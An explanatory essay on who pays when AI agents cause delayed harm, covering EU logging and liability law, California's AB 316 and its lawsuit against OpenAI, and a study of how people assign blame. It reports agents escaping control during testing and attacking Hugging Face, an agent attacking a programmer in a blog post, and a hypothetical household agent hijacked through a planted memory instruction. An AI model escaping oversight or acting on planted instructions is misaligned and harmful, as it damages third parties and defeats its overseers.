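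It is unclear whether anyone has to file these reports yet. The European Union's *Article 73* gives a starting date of 2 August 2026, but the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that define them. The exemption for existing systems also suggests the duty has no practical effect for now.

A separate duty to report serious incidents matters more to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, it covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The duty has applied since August 2025 but sets no minimum period for keeping customers' requests.

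### Agents outside the rules

Even in 2028, the logging rules would not cover many of the agents that have caused harm so far. A general programming agent does not become high-risk just because someone could misuse it. The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so it probably excludes whoever ran MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a volunteer programmer in a blog post. The Act exempts military systems. It also exempts research and testing before a product's release, so it would hardly have applied to the internal model behind most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

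An operator who intends harm can also ignore the duty to keep logs, since a fine for missing logs is much less serious than prosecution for what the logs would have shown. The rules are more useful for getting evidence from companies that had no part in the plan.

### Suing the manufacturer

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A manufacturer has to pay for damage caused by a defect in its product, even if it was not careless. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. Property and data used solely for work do not count, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use the directive.

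Under the directive, the claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. The preamble gives the example of a product without legally required logging, though this will have little effect for AI systems until the AI Act's logging rules apply.

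If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for example because the technology is complex, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose a household agent deletes a family's photographs five months after a stranger planted an instruction in its memory. The family argues that an agent so easy to hijack is defective, and asks for the logs. If the manufacturer has the logs and refuses to hand them over, the court presumes the defect. If the manufacturer deleted them on schedule before anyone asked, the presumption may not arise, because there is nothing to disclose. The family would then have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty. A manufacturer might therefore do better by deleting logs early than by keeping them and refusing to disclose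 them, even though the law is meant to help victims get evidence.

The family could recover its full loss from the manufacturer even though the stranger contributed to it. The stranger might remain unknown.

The time limits for claims and penalties are much longer than the minimum for keeping logs.

| Rule | Length | Runs from |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping logs under the AI Act | At least 6 months | Presumably when the system makes the log |
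| Reporting a serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | When the company learns of it |
| Penalties from the EU's AI Office | 5 years | The breach, or its end if it continues |
| Suing under the Product Liability Directive | 3 years | When the victim knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is liable |
| Final deadline for suing | 10 years, or 25 for injuries slow to appear | When the product reached the market |

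In the earlier example, the harm comes on day 150 and the provider deletes logs after 180 days. A victim who learned everything necessary that day could sue until around day 1,245, but the provider would delete the last relevant log on day 330. Unless someone had asked the provider to preserve the logs, none would exist for the final two and a half years in which the victim could sue.

### The directive that the EU withdrew

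The Product Liability Directive targets manufacturers and sellers, so it does not help a victim sue someone who only used an agent. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have covered claims against anyone at fault, including operators.

The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, partly to help victims find out whom to sue. People who had not yet sued could also have sought such an order, if they had already asked for the evidence and been refused. Courts could also have ordered a company to preserve the evidence. In some circumstances they could have presumed that the defendant's fault led to what the AI did, but the victim would still have had to prove that the AI's output caused the damage.

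For delayed harm, disclosure before a lawsuit would probably have been the most valuable part, because a victim cannot sue an operator without knowing its name. But this power covered only high-risk systems, so it would have missed many of the same agents as the logging rules.

### California and the autonomy defence

California limits what defendants can argue once they have been identified. Under AB 316, a state law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

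Under the law, a defendant can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or put part of the fault on someone else. The plaintiff still has the burden of proving that this defendant developed, modified or used the AI. In a California court, MJ Rathbun's operator could not escape liability just by saying that the agent acted on its own, but could argue that nobody expects a programming agent to attack a critic.

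Foreseeability is central to California's own case against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment with safeguards removed, and that it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how closely it supervised such tests.

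California is suing OpenAI under its laws on unfair business practices and public nuisances. It wants the court to order the defendants to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them, and each pay $2,500 per violation (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). It also pointed to the technical report and independent review it had published.

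Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the case will depend on what the company knew and did beforehand. OpenAI holds most of that evidence. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI told the state's investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, while Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The two counts may use different definitions, and no court has tested these allegations yet. Still, if a state with subpoena powers struggles to get records from a company that admits its role, a private victim will probably struggle more.

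### Finding the operator first

AB 316 and the Product Liability Directive help determine who has to pay once there is a defendant, but they do much less to help a victim find the person who gave an agent its task.

The directive has one rule for finding a manufacturer. If the victim cannot identify a liable company in the EU, the seller must name one, or its own supplier, within a month or become liable. The directive has no such rule for operators, so a model provider that cannot say which customer ran an agent does not take on that customer's liability.

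Extending the rule to model providers would give them a strong reason to keep account records, but also a reason to demand identity documents from every customer. The extended rule also seems harsh on a provider that checked its customers properly but was deceived by a stolen identity. A milder version would make providers liable only if they failed to keep the records the law required.

### Whom people treat as the cause

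Jurors may have their own intuitions about whether a person or an AI caused a harm. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested such intuitions in five online studies of British and American adults. Participants read a short story in which an AI hacked bank accounts and people lost money. They rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the result. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without each party's contribution.

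One study, with about 160 people, varied who had made the decisions. Each participant read one of three versions.

| Version of the story | Human as cause | AI as cause | Blame for human | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tells the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Human tells the AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the aim and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

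People usually pick the party closest to the harm as its main cause, but participants in the first version picked the human, who was further away. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants thought the AI had little freedom to refuse. Ratings hardly differed between the second and third versions. Even when the AI chose everything, participants rated the human near the middle of the scale, so they saw the human as more than a bystander.

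In another study with the roles swapped, an AI told a human to hack the accounts, and participants again rated the human as the greater cause, this time by about 83 to 57. People seem to blame a human more than an AI in the same position, whether the human gives the order or carries it out.

Participants rated the user lower when the story included a developer that had skipped its safety tests, and they rated that developer about as causal as the AI. In a further study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the AI decided to hack, the user's causal rating was 25, compared with 51 when the story presented the AI as one system, even though the user's actions were the same in both.

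These results make the original instruction more important as evidence. An operator who ordered a hack belongs in the first row of the table, but if the record of that instruction has expired and only the record of the agent's actions remains, a jury might see the case as closer to the second row. A defence lawyer could also benefit from describing the agent as many separate components. AB 316 stops a defendant from using the agent's autonomy as a formal defence, but it may not change how jurors think about causes.

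Real trials differ from the experiments in ways that could matter. Participants were told who had decided what, which is often the main dispute in a trial. They also did not deliberate or hear a judge explain the law. None of the studies varied the delay between the instruction and the harm.

### Keeping everyone's records

The simplest way to avoid losing records of instructions is to require model providers to keep all their logs for as long as victims can sue. The case for this is strongest when providers would otherwise delete the record of an instruction before the harm occurs.

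The objection to keeping these logs is that nearly all of them record people who have harmed nobody. The logs could be stolen or misused, and people who know that a company will keep their words for ten years may stop asking about sensitive subjects.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a milder scheme. The scheme, a 2006 directive, made telephone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but found that the directive covered practically everyone, including people with no link to any crime. It also found that the directive lacked adequate limits on officials' access, such as prior approval by a court or an independent body.

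That directive did not cover the content of messages. A log of everything people ask a model is almost all content, so a law forcing every provider to keep such logs for years would intrude more seriously on privacy, and courts would very probably strike it down. The AI Act's six-month rule is easier to defend because it covers only certain systems and concerns records of how they operate.

The court has since been more lenient about records that identify people without revealing much about their lives. In 2020 it accepted that a law may require companies to keep the IP addresses behind internet connections for a limited time, to fight serious crime. This suggests a compromise for agents, in which providers delete conversations fairly soon but keep account details, payment records and hashes of the logs for longer. Investigators could then identify the customer behind an account and check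 any surviving copy of the instruction against the hashes.

### Preserving only what an investigation needs

The usual alternative to keeping everything is targeted preservation, in which the authorities order a company to stop deleting particular records and then seek permission to read them. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to have a fast procedure for these orders. An order can last up to 90 days, and countries may allow renewals.

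The European Union's 2026 amendments similarly let the AI Office order some companies to keep the data it needs to check whether they are obeying the AI Act. The power covers companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. But the office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so it could not simply pass a customer's logs to a victim who wanted to sue.

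Preservation orders can also be broad. In May 2025 a New York court hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to keep chatbot output it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this would harm users' privacy, and the obligation to keep new data ended that September. Until then, the order came close to requiring the blanket retention that targeted preservation is supposed to avoid. An order about a harmful agent should name an account, a time window or a piece of text wherever possible.

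Even a well-drafted preservation order protects only records that still exist, so it cannot recover an instruction that the provider deleted before the harm. Targeted preservation therefore keeps records from being deleted during a slow investigation, but it does not help if the operator delayed the harm until after the deletion.

A narrower retention rule could close part of that gap. When an agent schedules a task for a future date, the company hosting the agent could keep the instruction that led to it until six months after the task runs. The company would keep an instruction given in March for a task in December until the following June, while ordinary conversations would expire as usual. The rule would not cover an agent running on its owner's computer, where the model provider may not be able to tell that a scheduled task is still waiting.
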